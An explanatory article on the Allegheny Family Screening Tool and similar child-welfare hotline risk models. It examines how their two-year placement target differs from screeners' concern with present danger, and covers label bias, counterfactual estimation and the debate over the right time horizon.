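# When frontline workers and a predictive risk tool pursue different goals in social-service decisions

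## Hotline screening and the two-year risk score

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive several million referrals a year, which are hotline reports that someone may be abusing or neglecting a child. For each referral, a worker decides whether to send an investigator, often within minutes and without meeting the family. Some agencies give these workers a risk score that a statistical model computes from government records about the people named in the report. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) as the first automated model of this kind in child protection. Two of the paper's three authors helped build the tool. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it since August 2016.

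Developers train such a model to predict one recorded event, called its target variable. For the AFST, the main event has always been placement, the removal of a child from home into foster or other out-of-home care, within two years of the referral. Those two years are the prediction horizon. No database fully records maltreatment, so placement serves as a proxy, or recorded stand-in, for it. The hotline worker is often trying to decide something else, such as whether the child is safe this week. The difference between what the worker is trying to decide and what the target variable measures is called a target mismatch.

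The tool scores neglect reports that range from inadequate housing to poor hygiene, according to *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*, a digest of press reporting from the National Criminal Justice Association. Suppose a teacher reports that an eight-year-old keeps coming to school unwashed. The child has no injuries and seems at ease, but county records show five earlier referrals, a parent's recent stay in jail and an older sibling in foster care, and the score is near the top of the scale. The screener may be right that nothing in the call points to danger this week. The score may also be accurate, because an unusually large share of children with records like these enter foster care within two years.

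### From the call to the investigation

Calls reach the county through ChildLine, the state hotline, or the county's own line. State staff sort each referral into one of two legal categories. Allegations of abuse or severe neglect fall under "child protective services" (CPS), and the rest, mostly neglect, fall under "general protective services" (GPS). The county must investigate every CPS referral, starting within 24 hours, so the score does not affect whether it investigates them. Screeners have discretion only over GPS referrals, which made up 79 percent of the total in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

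For a GPS referral, the call screener first questions the person who made the report and then searches the records. Allegheny unusually links its child-welfare files with those of its jail, juvenile probation office, and mental-health, addiction and homelessness services. Screeners can look up every child, parent, alleged perpetrator and other adult in the household, and a full search can take hours. The methodology report in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019) notes that before the AFST the county had no way to make screeners use these records consistently. A screener might give a father's recent arrest great weight in one referral and overlook a similar arrest in another.

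The screener then rates the child's situation for risk and for safety, and only afterwards runs the AFST. After seeing the score, the screener makes a recommendation and the supervisor decides. In a limited number of referrals, a worker visits the family before the decision, which the county calls a field screen. Before the county introduced the tool, staff could not screen out a GPS referral involving a child of six or younger without a visit. When it introduced the tool, the county changed the rule to require a visit when the allegation affected a child of three or younger, when the children were schooled at home or online, or when a family had reached its fourth referral in two years without an investigation. Screeners could also ask for a visit whenever they wanted to know more.

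If the supervisor screens the referral out, the county closes it and may tell the family about other services. If the supervisor screens it in, an investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and has up to 60 days to finish. The investigator and a supervisor then decide whether to open a case for continuing services. A court orders the child's removal when there are imminent and unresolved safety concerns. The removal that the model predicts therefore depends on a safety judgment, which an investigator and a judge make later with evidence that nobody has at the hotline. The county withholds the score from investigators because an ethical review warned that a high number might lead them to find what they expected.

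An investigation can also bring help. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) notes that many referred families have needs that affect well-being but do not endanger the child, and that most services used to be available only after the office opened a case. In 2023 the county began to offer in-home support, transport and household goods during the investigation itself. In the 2024–25 fiscal year, 1,759 families received this help and 1,383 of them never had a case opened, although some presumably would not have had one anyway. A screener who sends a struggling but safe family to an investigator may be doing so more to get the family support than out of concern about danger.

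### Safety, risk and the legal standard

Child-protection practice distinguishes safety from risk. Safety is about present or impending danger, such as when a parent has left a toddler alone tonight. Risk is the likelihood of harm over a longer period, and it can be high even in a home where nothing is wrong today. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), who include designers of the AFST, describe how screeners rate both in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making*. Screeners rate risk as low (1), moderate (2) or high (3), and safety as no safety threat (1), impending danger (2) or present danger (3). The overall rating is the product of the two scores. A high-risk child who faces no safety threat and a low-risk child in present danger therefore both score 3, although the second child needs a faster response.

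Official names and descriptions sometimes blur the distinction. Oregon's child-welfare agency called its model the Safety at Screening Tool, but according to Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Tool* (2019), the model predicted whether a report would lead to a removal if the agency investigated it.

Pennsylvania law lets screeners consider future risk as well as present danger. It lets the county decide whether to investigate a GPS referral, and the county's investigations of these referrals assess both risk and safety. Between April 2010 and May 2016, staff screened out 52 percent of about 116,000 GPS referrals. Their recorded reasons included that the information did not meet the legal definition of maltreatment, or that a field screen had found neither risk nor a safety concern. The tool's designers also describe screening as considering both evidence that abuse or neglect has occurred and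 the probability of future harm if the agency does nothing. They acknowledge that people in the field disagree about how far an assessment at this stage should look beyond the immediate crisis. A screener who focuses on this week and a supervisor who gives weight to the next two years are following different readings of the job, both of which the law permits.

Colorado ties the decision more tightly to the new allegation. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, explain how one county there prepared its workers for a similar tool. State law requires workers to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse, whatever the score, even if the child has no history. When a child has a long history, and so probably a high score, workers should not investigate if the new allegation falls short of the state's definition of abuse or neglect. A high score can still help them assess an allegation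 that meets the definition.

### How the AFST turns records into a score

The first version drew on 76,964 records from referrals made between April 2010 and April 2014, with one record for each child on each referral. For everyone named in a referral, the designers assembled more than 800 variables from child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation, public-benefit and behavioral-health records, together with the poverty level of the ZIP code. They measured much of this history over the previous 90, 180, 365 and 548 days, so that a jail booking last month could count differently from one a year ago. A regression then weighted each variable by how well it helped predict the target, and 112 variables kept a nonzero weight. The weights reflect correlations, so a variable may have a large weight without causing the outcome, and the designers warned that even researchers could not interpret the weights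 one by one.

When a screener runs the tool, the software applies these weights to each child's records and produces a probability. The county converts that probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering 5 percent of the children in the historical data, and shows the screener only the highest score of any child on the referral. Because the scores span unequal ranges of probability, two children who both score 19 may differ more in their estimated probability than a child who scores 6 and one who scores 10, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out.

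A high score leaves considerable doubt about whether a child will be removed from home. APHSA's *Prediction Learning Prevention in Child Welfare Part 2* (2020), a set of slides from the American Public Human Services Association, reports how the second version of the model performed on test data. The model flagged 23.8 percent of referrals as high-risk, and 47.6 percent of those ended in a removal within two years. The flagged referrals included 53.7 percent of all those that led to removal. The designers trained and tested the model only on referrals that the county had investigated, and for most children screened out, nobody knows what an investigation would have led to.

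The county has attached rules to both ends of the scale and has changed them over time.

| | Version 1, August 2016 to November 2018 | Version 2, from December 2018 | Rules in force in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | Placement, or re-referral, within two years | Court-ordered placement within two years | Court-ordered placement within two years |
| Highest scores | Placement score of 18 or more: "mandatory" screen-in | 18–20 with a child aged 16 or under: screen-in by default | 18–20 with a child under 16: screen-in by default |
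| Lowest scores | No rule | 1–10 with every child aged 12 or over: screen-out recommended | 1–12 with every child aged 7 or over: screen-out by default |

Supervisors could override the "mandatory" rule for the highest scores from the start, provided that they documented it. An override is a worker's decision that departs from what the score or its protocol recommends. Version 2 requires a written justification for overrides. According to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the high-risk protocol covered 24 percent of referrals at that point and the low-risk protocol 4 percent. For these referrals, the screen showed a notice instead of the score. For the other 72 percent, the screener saw the score on a green-to-red bar and received no recommendation.

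In an April 2024 review of research, Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that supervisors override both defaults "regularly." The low-risk rule has since been extended to families with seven-year-olds. The designers had already recognized that the first version's score, which was built from records, could miss an acute incident that the caller had just described, and the broader rule makes that failure more serious. When a family has few records but the allegation is frightening, the family depends on the supervisor to override the default.

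### The change of target in December 2018

Version 1 contained two models. One estimated the probability of placement within two years if the county screened the referral in. The other estimated the probability of re-referral, a later report about the same child, within two years if the county screened it out. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child. If an older child scored 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and a younger one scored 7 and 11, the screener saw 15. The screener could not tell from the number alone whether it was a score for placement or for re-referral.

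Version 2 dropped the re-referral model. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that a high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute, or repeated calls about one unresolved issue, more than serious abuse. Black children are also most overrepresented at the reporting stage, and a model trained to predict reports reproduces that disparity. Screeners found that referrals with high re-referral scores did not seem to warrant investigation. A comparison with hospital injury records suggested that the re-referral scores added nothing to the placement scores. Chouldechova and colleagues add that the county's leaders had never found the re-referral model persuasive.

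The same revision added the current allegation to the inputs. Screeners relied heavily on the allegation, and the designers suspected that Version 1 had lost credibility with them by ignoring it. The change narrowed the difference in information between screener and model, but the allegation still served a different purpose for each. In Version 2, an allegation raises or lowers the score according to how well that type of allegation has predicted placement in the past, while the screener reads it for what it implies about the child's situation now. For practical reasons, the designers also removed public-benefit data and most behavioral-health fields, whose definitions had shifted, and added birth records.

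Which version the county runs in 2026 is less clear. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's public page as of October 2026, describes the tool as in use but gives no version number. In November 2025, the department's documentation page still listed Version 2, rolled out in December 2018, as the latest. There has probably been at least one revision since, because the April 2024 review labels the scores from July 2019 to December 2020 "V3", and *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) dates the full implementation of the updated score to 27 October 2019. The target seems to have stayed the same, because the April 2024 review still defines it as removal by a judge's order within two years. The 2026 page instead describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing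 harm within two years", although removal is only a proxy for harm.

### Why placement, and why two years

The designers wanted to predict future harm but had no direct record of it. Measuring it cleanly would have required a group of referred children with whom the agency had not intervened for two years, and no agency has such a group. Deaths and near-fatal injuries were too rare to use. Between April 2010 and February 2015, the county had 21 children with such an incident more than 50 days after a referral, and screeners had closed 10 of those referrals. Confirmed maltreatment was also unsuitable because General Protective Services (GPS) investigations do not produce a very meaningful finding.

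The two remaining outcomes, re-referral and placement in foster care, each corresponded to a way screening can go wrong. Screeners can spare a child an investigation if the child is unlikely to be reported again. When a child is likely to enter foster care, risk and need are probably concentrated in the family, so an investigation is more likely to be worth the intrusion.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two reasons for relying on placement. The first is that it is directly observable and, in their judgment, a good proxy for severe maltreatment. The second is that call screeners do not decide it. If the model predicted an outcome that screeners determine, a high score could prompt them to bring that outcome about, and later data would then seem to confirm the score. Predicting placement weakens this loop but does not remove it, because screeners still decide whether an investigator looks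 at the family at all. In the historical data, 13 percent of children screened in were placed within two years, compared with 5 percent of those screened out. Choosing an outcome that screeners do not decide also does not address the concern that placement reflects how the agency responds to families as much as what happens to children. That concern led the designers to check the scores against hospital records.

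The designers deliberately chose to predict what they called "long arc risk", on the model of hospital tools that estimate a patient's chance of readmission. A doctor treating an emergency benefits from knowing that the patient is likely to be back within months, and the score was meant to do the same for a screener focused on the current allegation. Reviews of critical incidents in the county had found families who had been the subject of repeated calls. Each decision to screen out was defensible on its own, but the whole history pointed to the need for an investigation. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, adopted in October 2026, lists the same problem, a failure to link repeated reports, among the common critiques of that state's intake process.

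The Version 1 score summarized history and what it implied for future risk. In a three-hour training session, trainers told screeners that the score did not reflect the current allegations or whether those allegations met the threshold for opening a case. Screeners had to combine the score with the information from the call themselves.

The screener is deciding what to do this week, while the target covers removals over two years, though these are not spread evenly across that period. In the designers' figures for Version 1, 16.7 percent of the referrals in the mandatory screen-in group led to placement within one year and 22.3 percent within two, so about three quarters of the removals in that group came in the first year. The target combines families in which danger was close with families in which trouble built up slowly, and the screener cannot tell from a high score which kind of family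 the call is about.

The choice of target also affects how the county judges its screeners. When the designers scored past referrals, they found that staff had screened out 25 percent of the highest-scoring group and investigated 24 percent of the lowest. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services treats such mismatches as a sign of inconsistent screening. Some surely did reflect inconsistency, given how haphazardly screeners could use the records. But the figures measure error only if placement within two years is the right standard. A screener who judged present danger perfectly would also screen out some high-scoring referrals and investigate some low-scoring ones.

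### The Colorado tools

Douglas, Larimer and Arapahoe counties in Colorado have adopted similar tools. Grimon and Mills describe the one that Larimer County introduced through a randomized trial in November 2020. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the AFST's design, built it with colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics. It predicts removal from home within two years on the AFST's scale of 1 to 20. It relies mainly on the household's past involvement with child protection and does not use the current allegation. Teams of about six workers decide which referrals to investigate. They meet each weekday morning, read out the allegation, look up the records, consult the score if they wish, and talk until they agree. No score sets a default decision, and the teams investigate about 30 percent of referrals. The display also shows the probability of removal for each score, which is under 0.5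 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20, but the workers appear to have used only the 1-to-20 score in their discussions.

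## How a worker's aim and a model's target come apart

Screeners and placement models both deal with what people call risk, but they estimate different quantities. The score estimates

P(Y = 1 | x)

where Y = 1 means that the child enters out-of-home care within 24 months, x is the recorded history of the people on the referral, and the vertical bar means "given". The designers learned this probability from families whom the county had already dealt with in its usual way, so it describes placement under past practice. Restricting Version 2 of the AFST to investigated children left 45,801 of the 82,211 records, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services, so its scores describe what has tended to happen to similar children after an investigation.

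The screener has to decide whether there should be an investigation at all. Let H₀ be the harm the child will suffer if the county closes the referral, H₁ the harm if it investigates, and c everything the caller says. The screener then needs

E[H₀ − H₁ | x, c]

which is the average harm that an investigation would prevent for a child in this position, over whatever period the screener has in mind. A screener who only wants to know whether the child is in danger is estimating H₀ and leaving out the subtraction.

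The two expressions cover different periods and outcomes, and they condition on different information (the terms to the right of the bar). They also differ in how they account for the agency's own decisions and in whether they measure a level of risk or a change in it.

### Two years or this week

A two-year score doesn't show when the risk is highest. Suppose two hypothetical children each have a 24 percent chance of placement within two years. The first child's risk is spread evenly, at one percentage point a month. The second child's risk is 20 points in the first month and four points over the next 23. An accurate model gives both children the same score, but a screener choosing where to send an investigator tomorrow would pick the second child.

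*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) describes the child-welfare system as responsible for every case with significant suspicion of present or impending danger. That description implies a short time frame. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026) uses the term "mismatched objectives" for situations such as a caseworker prioritizing immediate risk while the tool predicts re-referral over a longer period. The paper links such differences to selective or inconsistent reliance on a tool's output.

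### Harm and placement

Researchers use the term "construct" for something people care about but cannot record directly, such as harm to a child. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) uses "construct gap" for the difference between predicting placement and finding children at risk. Many children at risk do not need to leave home, because the agency can make them safer in other ways. For example, if a mother's violent partner has just moved out, her child may still be in danger that a protection order would reduce. A low score could accurately predict that the child won't be placed but give little indication of that danger. The paper also warns that a tool built around one narrow outcome may change the criteria people use. In this setting, that would mean screeners judging referrals by the likelihood of removal.

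The gap between placement and harm can be partly measured. Allegheny's designers trained the model to predict placement, but its scores also carry some information about harm. The designers linked the referral records to those of the region's main children's hospital and compared children on referrals that Version 2 would flag as high-risk with the other referred children. The flagged children had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital or emergency visit for an injury, and 1.46 times the odds of a visit for an abusive injury. Each one-point rise in the score was associated with about 0.074 more deaths or near-fatal injuries per 1,000 children.

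The link between the score and hospital visits for injuries was weaker for Black children. Their odds ratios were 1.41 for injuries and 1.23 for abusive injuries, compared with 1.89 and 1.60 for other children. The designers also tested the score against cancer, which a score that tracks abuse should not predict, and found no strong relationship overall. But among children who were not Black, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, about as high as for abusive injuries. Part of the association with hospital visits may therefore reflect something other than maltreatment, such as how often families use that hospital.

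A proxy can also relate to harm differently in different groups, which *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) calls label bias. By the paper's criterion, placement would be an unbiased proxy for harm if children who suffered the same harm were equally likely to enter care whatever their group. If agencies watch one group more closely, the same harm will lead to removal more often in that group. A model could then predict placement equally well for every group even though a given score meant less harm in the closely watched group. Testing the model against placement records would not reveal this, because the bias is in the records. The paper's motivating example is a health program that used predicted spending as a proxy for medical need. At the same score, Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients.

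### The agency's part in the outcome

Screening decisions affect the outcomes that later appear in the records. In the county's figures for children referred between spring 2010 and April 2014, two outcomes move in opposite directions.

| Initial decision | Placed within two years | Re-referred within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in | 13% | 45% |
| Screened out | 5% | 53% |
| All children | 9% | 49% |

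Judged by placement, the children whom screeners sent for investigation look riskier than the rest. Judged by re-referral, they look safer. Each eight-point gap combines two things:

gap between the groups = selection + effect of the decision

Selection is the difference that would have existed if the county had closed every referral. The effect is the change that screening in caused for the children screened in.

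Screeners choose the more worrying referrals, which probably raises the placement rate among screened-in children. It is less clear whether the decision to screen in raises or lowers that rate. An investigation is the usual route to removal, so it makes the agency more likely to find grounds for one, but it can also bring help that keeps the family together. The designers reasoned that if screening in prevented placements, screened-in children should enter care less often than the others. If many placements were going to happen anyway, good screening would produce the pattern in the table. The 5 percent of screened-out children who entered care presumably did so after a later report led to an investigation.

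Screened-in children were re-referred less often than screened-out children (45 percent versus 53 percent), which suggests that investigations and services reduced later reports. The size of that effect depends on how many screened-in children would have been re-referred if the county had closed their cases. If that figure were, hypothetically, 58 percent, selection would contribute plus five points (58 minus 53) and the decision minus 13 (45 minus 58). If it were 50 percent, selection would contribute minus three points and the decision minus five. The second case is plausible if screeners were already closing many referrals that came from repeated calls about custody disputes. The table cannot show which is right. Fewer reports may also mean only that a teacher who knew about the investigation saw no need to call again.

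*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) used a randomized comparison, which removes the selection among families. It studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where investigation supervisors received a risk score for some cases and not for others. Access to the score increased placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and it reduced later referrals. The agency's actions therefore moved placements and later referrals in opposite directions. Using a score can also change how often children enter care, which is the event that the AFST and similar tools predict.

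The main danger of a model trained on past records is that it can score families as low-risk because the agency helped them. For example, one kind of family might usually have done well because an investigator arranged treatment for a parent's addiction. These families would look low-risk in the records, and if screeners began closing their referrals because of low scores, the families would lose the help that had kept their risk low.

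### What the caller says

Even with a perfect target, the model would lack much of what the screener hears. Version 2 of the AFST records the allegation only as yes-or-no fields for broad categories, such as physical maltreatment, truancy, caregiver substance abuse, inadequate housing and "imminent risks". A bruise on a baby's neck and a slap to a teenager's face could both be marked as physical maltreatment. Separate fields record the child's age and whether the call came in the morning. No field holds the caller's description of the bruise or of a father's changing explanation.

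The Colorado model does not use the allegation because, as Grimon and Mills explain, the text of an incoming referral never reaches the state servers that compute the score. In their study, 29 percent of the children had no family history with child protection, so their scores had to come from weaker predictors, such as demographic details.

The screener also misses things, because people are less consistent than the model at using the records and worse at combining the many pieces of information in them (x). The screener's advantage is the information from the call (c).

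### Risk and what a visit can change

Agencies can use a risk tool to find the riskiest cases or the cases where help would make the most difference. Coston and colleagues treat these as separate tasks, and the two groups may overlap very little. A family that has already been investigated five times may have a very high chance of placement that a sixth visit would hardly change. Another family may have a moderate risk that comes entirely from an unsafe heater, which a visitor could get repaired that day.

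Grimon and Mills describe the difference in terms of treatment effects. A score estimates how likely a bad outcome is, while a worker may also consider how much one more investigation would improve the child's prospects. Grimon and Mills do not observe workers weighing this, but they offer it as one explanation for results in their trial.

The subtraction in E[H₀ − H₁ | x, c] also accounts for harm that the agency causes, because H₁ includes it. Allegheny's designers acknowledge that an investigation can damage a family, through stigma or disruption at home, and they argue that society should want fewer investigations, other things being equal. For a family with little to gain, the expected benefit of an investigation may be negative even when the placement score is high.

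### A causal map of the problem

Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, bring several of these problems into one diagram. It has five elements:

- X, the recorded information that the model can use
- Z, the information that only the human has, such as details from a phone call
- D, the decision
- Y*, the outcome that the human cares about, which nobody records
- Y, the recorded proxy that the model predicts

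Arrows show what influences what. X and Z both affect the human's decision, while only X affects the model's prediction. The important arrows for screening run from the decision (D) to what happens to the child (Y*) and to what the records later show (Y), because an investigation can change both. The paper's term for such outcomes is decision-dependent. Guessing the calories in a photographed meal does not change the meal, so that outcome is decision-independent. Laboratory experiments on how people use algorithms often rely on tasks like this, which makes their results harder to apply to a hotline.

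From this diagram they derive several sources of bias in a model's target. Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between Y* and Y, and it can arise in either kind of task. The others arise only when the decision affects the outcome:

- Intervention effects occur because past decisions changed the outcomes in the data.
- Selective labels occur because some outcomes are visible only after one of the decisions. Placement is an example, since it follows an investigation.
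- Selection bias occurs because the people who received each decision were different to begin with.
- Confounding occurs when something in Z influenced both the decision and the outcome, so that no adjustment using X can fully separate them.

Guerdan and colleagues classify the AFST as a tool for "selective intervention", in which an agency wants to direct help to the people who would be at high risk without it. Estimating that risk requires a causal claim about what would have happened if the agency had not intervened.

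They also split building a model into two steps. In the measurement step, developers choose something in the records to stand for Y*. In the prediction step, they train a model to predict it. Checking the model's accuracy on held-back data tests only the prediction step. It can't show that placement was a good stand-in for harm, because the held-back data include placement but not harm.

To check the measurement step, the authors suggest training a model on one proxy and testing how well it predicts others, such as confirmed abuse or hospital visits. They also recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment proposed by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which one imagines a tool that predicts its target perfectly and lists the concerns that remain. For example, a screener who knew exactly which children would enter care within two years would still not know which children are in danger now,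 or whether a visit would help them.

### Estimating risk without an investigation

Coston and colleagues offer a way to correct for the problem shown in the diagram, the agency's influence on outcomes. The standard approach trains a model on everyone in the records and estimates E[Y | x], the rate of bad outcomes under the decisions the agency made. Their counterfactual model estimates E[Y₀ | x], where Y₀ is the outcome the child would have if the agency screened the referral out. They train it only on screened-out referrals, then apply it to every new referral.

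This works under three assumptions. The decision about one family must not affect the outcomes of another. Every kind of family must have had some chance of being screened out, because otherwise there are no examples to learn from. And x must contain everything that influenced both the screening decision and the outcome. This last condition is called exchangeability, and no test can confirm it.

Checking such a model is difficult, because nobody knows what would have happened to the screened-in children without an investigation. For each referral, the authors start with the model's prediction s₀(x) and add a correction based on what actually happened to screened-out families:

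s₀(x) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π(x))] × (Y − s₀(x))

T is 1 if screeners investigated the referral and 0 if they closed it, and π(x) is the estimated chance that they would investigate a referral of that type. The correction is zero for an investigated referral. For a closed one, it is the outcome model's error, weighted more heavily if screeners seldom closed referrals of that type. If they investigated 75 percent of such referrals, each closed one counts four times, because it also represents three similar referrals that screeners investigated. The average remains accurate if either the model of outcomes or the model of screening decisions is right, so statisticians call the method doubly robust.

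One simulation included each case's outcome both with and without treatment. Without treatment, 40 percent of cases would have had a bad outcome. The records showed only 17 percent, because more than half of the cases had received a treatment that cut the risk to a tenth. The standard model scored better on the usual evaluation, although the counterfactual model was better at estimating risk without treatment.

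They then used more than 30,000 Allegheny hotline calls, with re-referral within six months as the outcome. They could not use placement because the records show it only for families under investigation, so there is no way to learn whether a child would have been placed without an investigation. The standard model underestimated the risk of children whom the county had investigated. If each model had selected half of the calls for investigation, the standard model would have screened out nearly half of the children who later entered care, and the counterfactual model would have screened out 27 percent.

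The paper also tests how well each model ranked children by their chance of placement, which neither model had learned to predict. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen child who entered care received a higher score than a randomly chosen child who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The standard model scored 0.48 and the counterfactual model 0.62. This supports the correction, though 0.62 is low enough to show that re-referral and placement are only loosely connected.

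The two approaches cover the differences between the screener's aim and the model's target unevenly.

| Difference | Guerdan and colleagues' diagram | Coston and colleagues' models |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Enters only through the definition of the outcome | Fixed by the choice of outcome, here six months |
| Harm or proxy | Covered, as outcome measurement error | Not covered, since re-referral is also a proxy |
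| Agency's own action | Covered, as intervention effects, selective labels and selection bias | Covered; this is what the models correct for |
| Information from the call | Covered, as information outside the model and possible confounding | Assumed to cause no bias |
| What a visit can change | Partly covered, through risk without intervention | Partly covered; the method can be adapted to rank cases by response |

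The assumption about information is the most doubtful one at a hotline. The Allegheny data in this study included coded allegations and the screeners' own ratings of risk and danger, which the authors thought captured most of what screeners used. But if screeners investigated because a caller sounded frightened, and that fear also reflected real danger, then the children in closed referrals were safer than their records suggest. A model trained on those referrals would underestimate the risk to the investigated children, which is the error the method was meant to remove.

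Analysts can easily overlook this problem. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked language models to write code for a hotline risk model, using invented records based on Allegheny's. The intended target was the risk of re-referral if the county screened the child out. With no hint about this target, six models tested in August 2026 never wrote code that estimated it. Five newer models wrote such code in 23 percent of their responses. In another 57 percent, they mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes but wrote code that did not account for this.

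The newer models almost always wrote correct code once the prompt included a plain-language explanation of how interventions affect outcomes and when workers would use the predictions. But even when the prompt specified training only on screened-out cases, 64 percent of their child-welfare responses with correct code listed none of the assumptions that make this approach valid.

### A worked example

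The choice of aim can reverse the order of two referrals, as an example with invented numbers shows. Family A has a long history with the county, and a school has now reported truancy. Family B has no history, and a neighbor has reported an injured toddler. Suppose the law leaves both decisions to the screener and the following probabilities are correct.

| | Family A: long history, truancy report | Family B: no history, injured toddler |
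|---|---|---|
| Placement within two years | 35% | 2% |
| Harm within 30 days, without a visit | 0.2% | 3% |
| Later harm, without a visit | 10% | 2% |
| Harm prevented if a visit averts half of near-term and 5% of later harm | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Harm prevented if a visit averts half of near-term and 30% of later harm | 3.1 points | 2.1 points |

A placement score ranks Family A far above Family B, but a screener concerned with the next month would choose Family B, where harm in that period is 15 times as likely. The benefit of a visit is the chance of harm multiplied by the share a visit would prevent, added across near-term and later harm. Suppose a visit would prevent half of near-term harm but only 5 percent of later harm. For Family A, the benefit would be 0.1 percentage points from near-term harm (half of 0.2) and 0.5 from later harm (5 percent of 10), or 0.6 in total. For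 Family B, it would be 1.5 (half of 3) and 0.1 (5 percent of 2), or 1.6 in total.

If a visit leads to lasting help and prevents 30 percent of later harm, Family A gains 3.1 points and Family B gains 2.1. If visits prevent less than 17.5 percent, Family B gains more. The placement probabilities stay at 35 and 2 percent in either case. A screener may therefore accept those probabilities and still disagree with the score about these families because of how much good they think the agency's services do.

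The calculation treats all harm as equally bad. If the screener thinks an injury to a toddler this month is twice as serious as the later harm, Family B again has the higher figure, 3.6 to 3.2, even with the more effective visits. Models of placement don't include this value judgment.

### How a score for another target can still help

These differences do not make a placement score useless to someone worried about harm. Grimon and Mills use a simple model of an expert with algorithmic support to explain why. The worker cannot see a family's risk r directly and has to rely on a signal

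m = r + ε

where ε is random error. A harm function then relates risk to what happens to the child. A sensible worker does not take the signal at face value, but moves from the average family toward the signal by an amount that depends on how reliable it is. In the standard form of such a model, with bell-shaped distributions, the best estimate is

estimate = (1 − λ) × average risk + λ × m

and the reliability weight λ is the variance of r divided by the sum of the variances of r and ε. A signal without error gets a weight of 1, and pure noise gets a weight of 0.

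Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of harm averages 10 percent across families and has a variance of 16. A worker who skims the records forms an impression whose error also has a variance of 16. The worker should then give the impression a weight of 0.5, so if it is 18 percent, the worker should estimate 14 percent. The average squared error of such estimates is 8, compared with 16 for a worker who knows nothing about the family and guesses 10 percent.

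Now the worker also gets a score that predicts placement. The score is the sum of the risk of harm, a part that concerns only placement, such as how closely the agency watches families of this kind, and random error. To a worker interested in harm, the part that concerns only placement is more noise. If the two sources of noise have a combined variance of 16, the score is no more reliable than the worker's own impression. Combining the score with that impression still lowers the average squared error from 8 to about 5.3. The score helps even though it predicts placement rather than harm, because its errors differ from the worker's.

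The result depends on conditions that may not hold in an agency. The score must contain information about harm that the worker does not already have. Grimon and Mills found that children with higher scores in their trial's control group later had more of the hospital visits associated with maltreatment, which suggests that the score contains information about harm but not that workers lacked it. The worker's errors and the score's must also be at least partly independent. Because both draw on the same records, a false report in a family's file could mislead both, and a worker who has already read the family's history may count it twice by also considering the score.

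The worker also has to know what the score predicts. Suppose a worker mistakes the placement score for a precise measure of harm, gives it a weight of 0.8 and stops relying on the records. With the numbers above, the average squared error rises to 10.9, compared with 8 from skimming the records without a score. Workers in the Colorado county knew the model's inputs and target. The authors think this knowledge helped the teams combine the score with the allegation. In their trial, teams with access to the score directed investigations better than teams without it.

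Finally, the part of the score that concerns only placement has to vary randomly across families. If it is higher for every family in a closely watched neighborhood, the errors will not cancel out. A worker who gives the score the same weight everywhere will overestimate harm on every referral from that neighborhood, however carefully the weight was chosen.

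## Arguments over which aim should govern screening

Data on how screeners and placement models perform can't settle which aim an agency should adopt, because the aim determines what counts as good performance.

The model's target doesn't settle which aim should govern screening either. "What we're really worried about is harm to kids," Erin Dalton, then a deputy director of the county's human services department, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017), adding that no perfect predictor of it existed. County leaders and the tool's designers want screening to take account of where a child's life seems to be heading, while some workers, along with advocates for parents and critics of prediction, think a hotline should respond to what the caller has reported.

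### The case for a long horizon

Neglect accounts for more than 70 percent of the cases reported to American child-protection agencies, according to the social-work researcher Annette Semanchin Jones in Medical Xpress' *Case workers need more holistic approach to identifying chronic child neglect* (2016). Norfolk PCC's *Norfolk Cumulative Harm Practice Resource 2026* (2026), guidance for English practitioners, describes neglect as building up over time and rarely appearing as one incident that demands immediate action. Practitioners call the result cumulative harm. Sheehan's definition, which Solgrid (2025) quotes in another British guide, covers events that may not justify intervention individually but together amount to chronic maltreatment.

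Screeners who judge each report separately may close all of them. Semanchin Jones found that workers find it hard to factor past allegations into a decision about a single incident.

Dalton, by then the department's director, made the same point from experience in WITF's *Computer program aimed at predicting child abuse debated* (2021). She said that when the county reviews its worst cases, it often finds an earlier call that staff had screened out. These reviews cover only cases that ended badly, so they can't show how many similar calls staff closed without any harm following. The county's figures on deaths and near-fatal injuries are a little more informative. Screeners had closed about half of the earlier referrals in those cases, close to their rate for referrals in general. This suggests that their decisions barely distinguished these children from others, although the number of cases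 is very small.

Supporters of a long horizon also see screening as the way into services. The designers argued that if families need an investigation to qualify for better help, that help counts as a benefit of investigating. On this view, a screener who closes a referral because nothing is wrong today may keep the family from getting parenting support that would have prevented problems next year.

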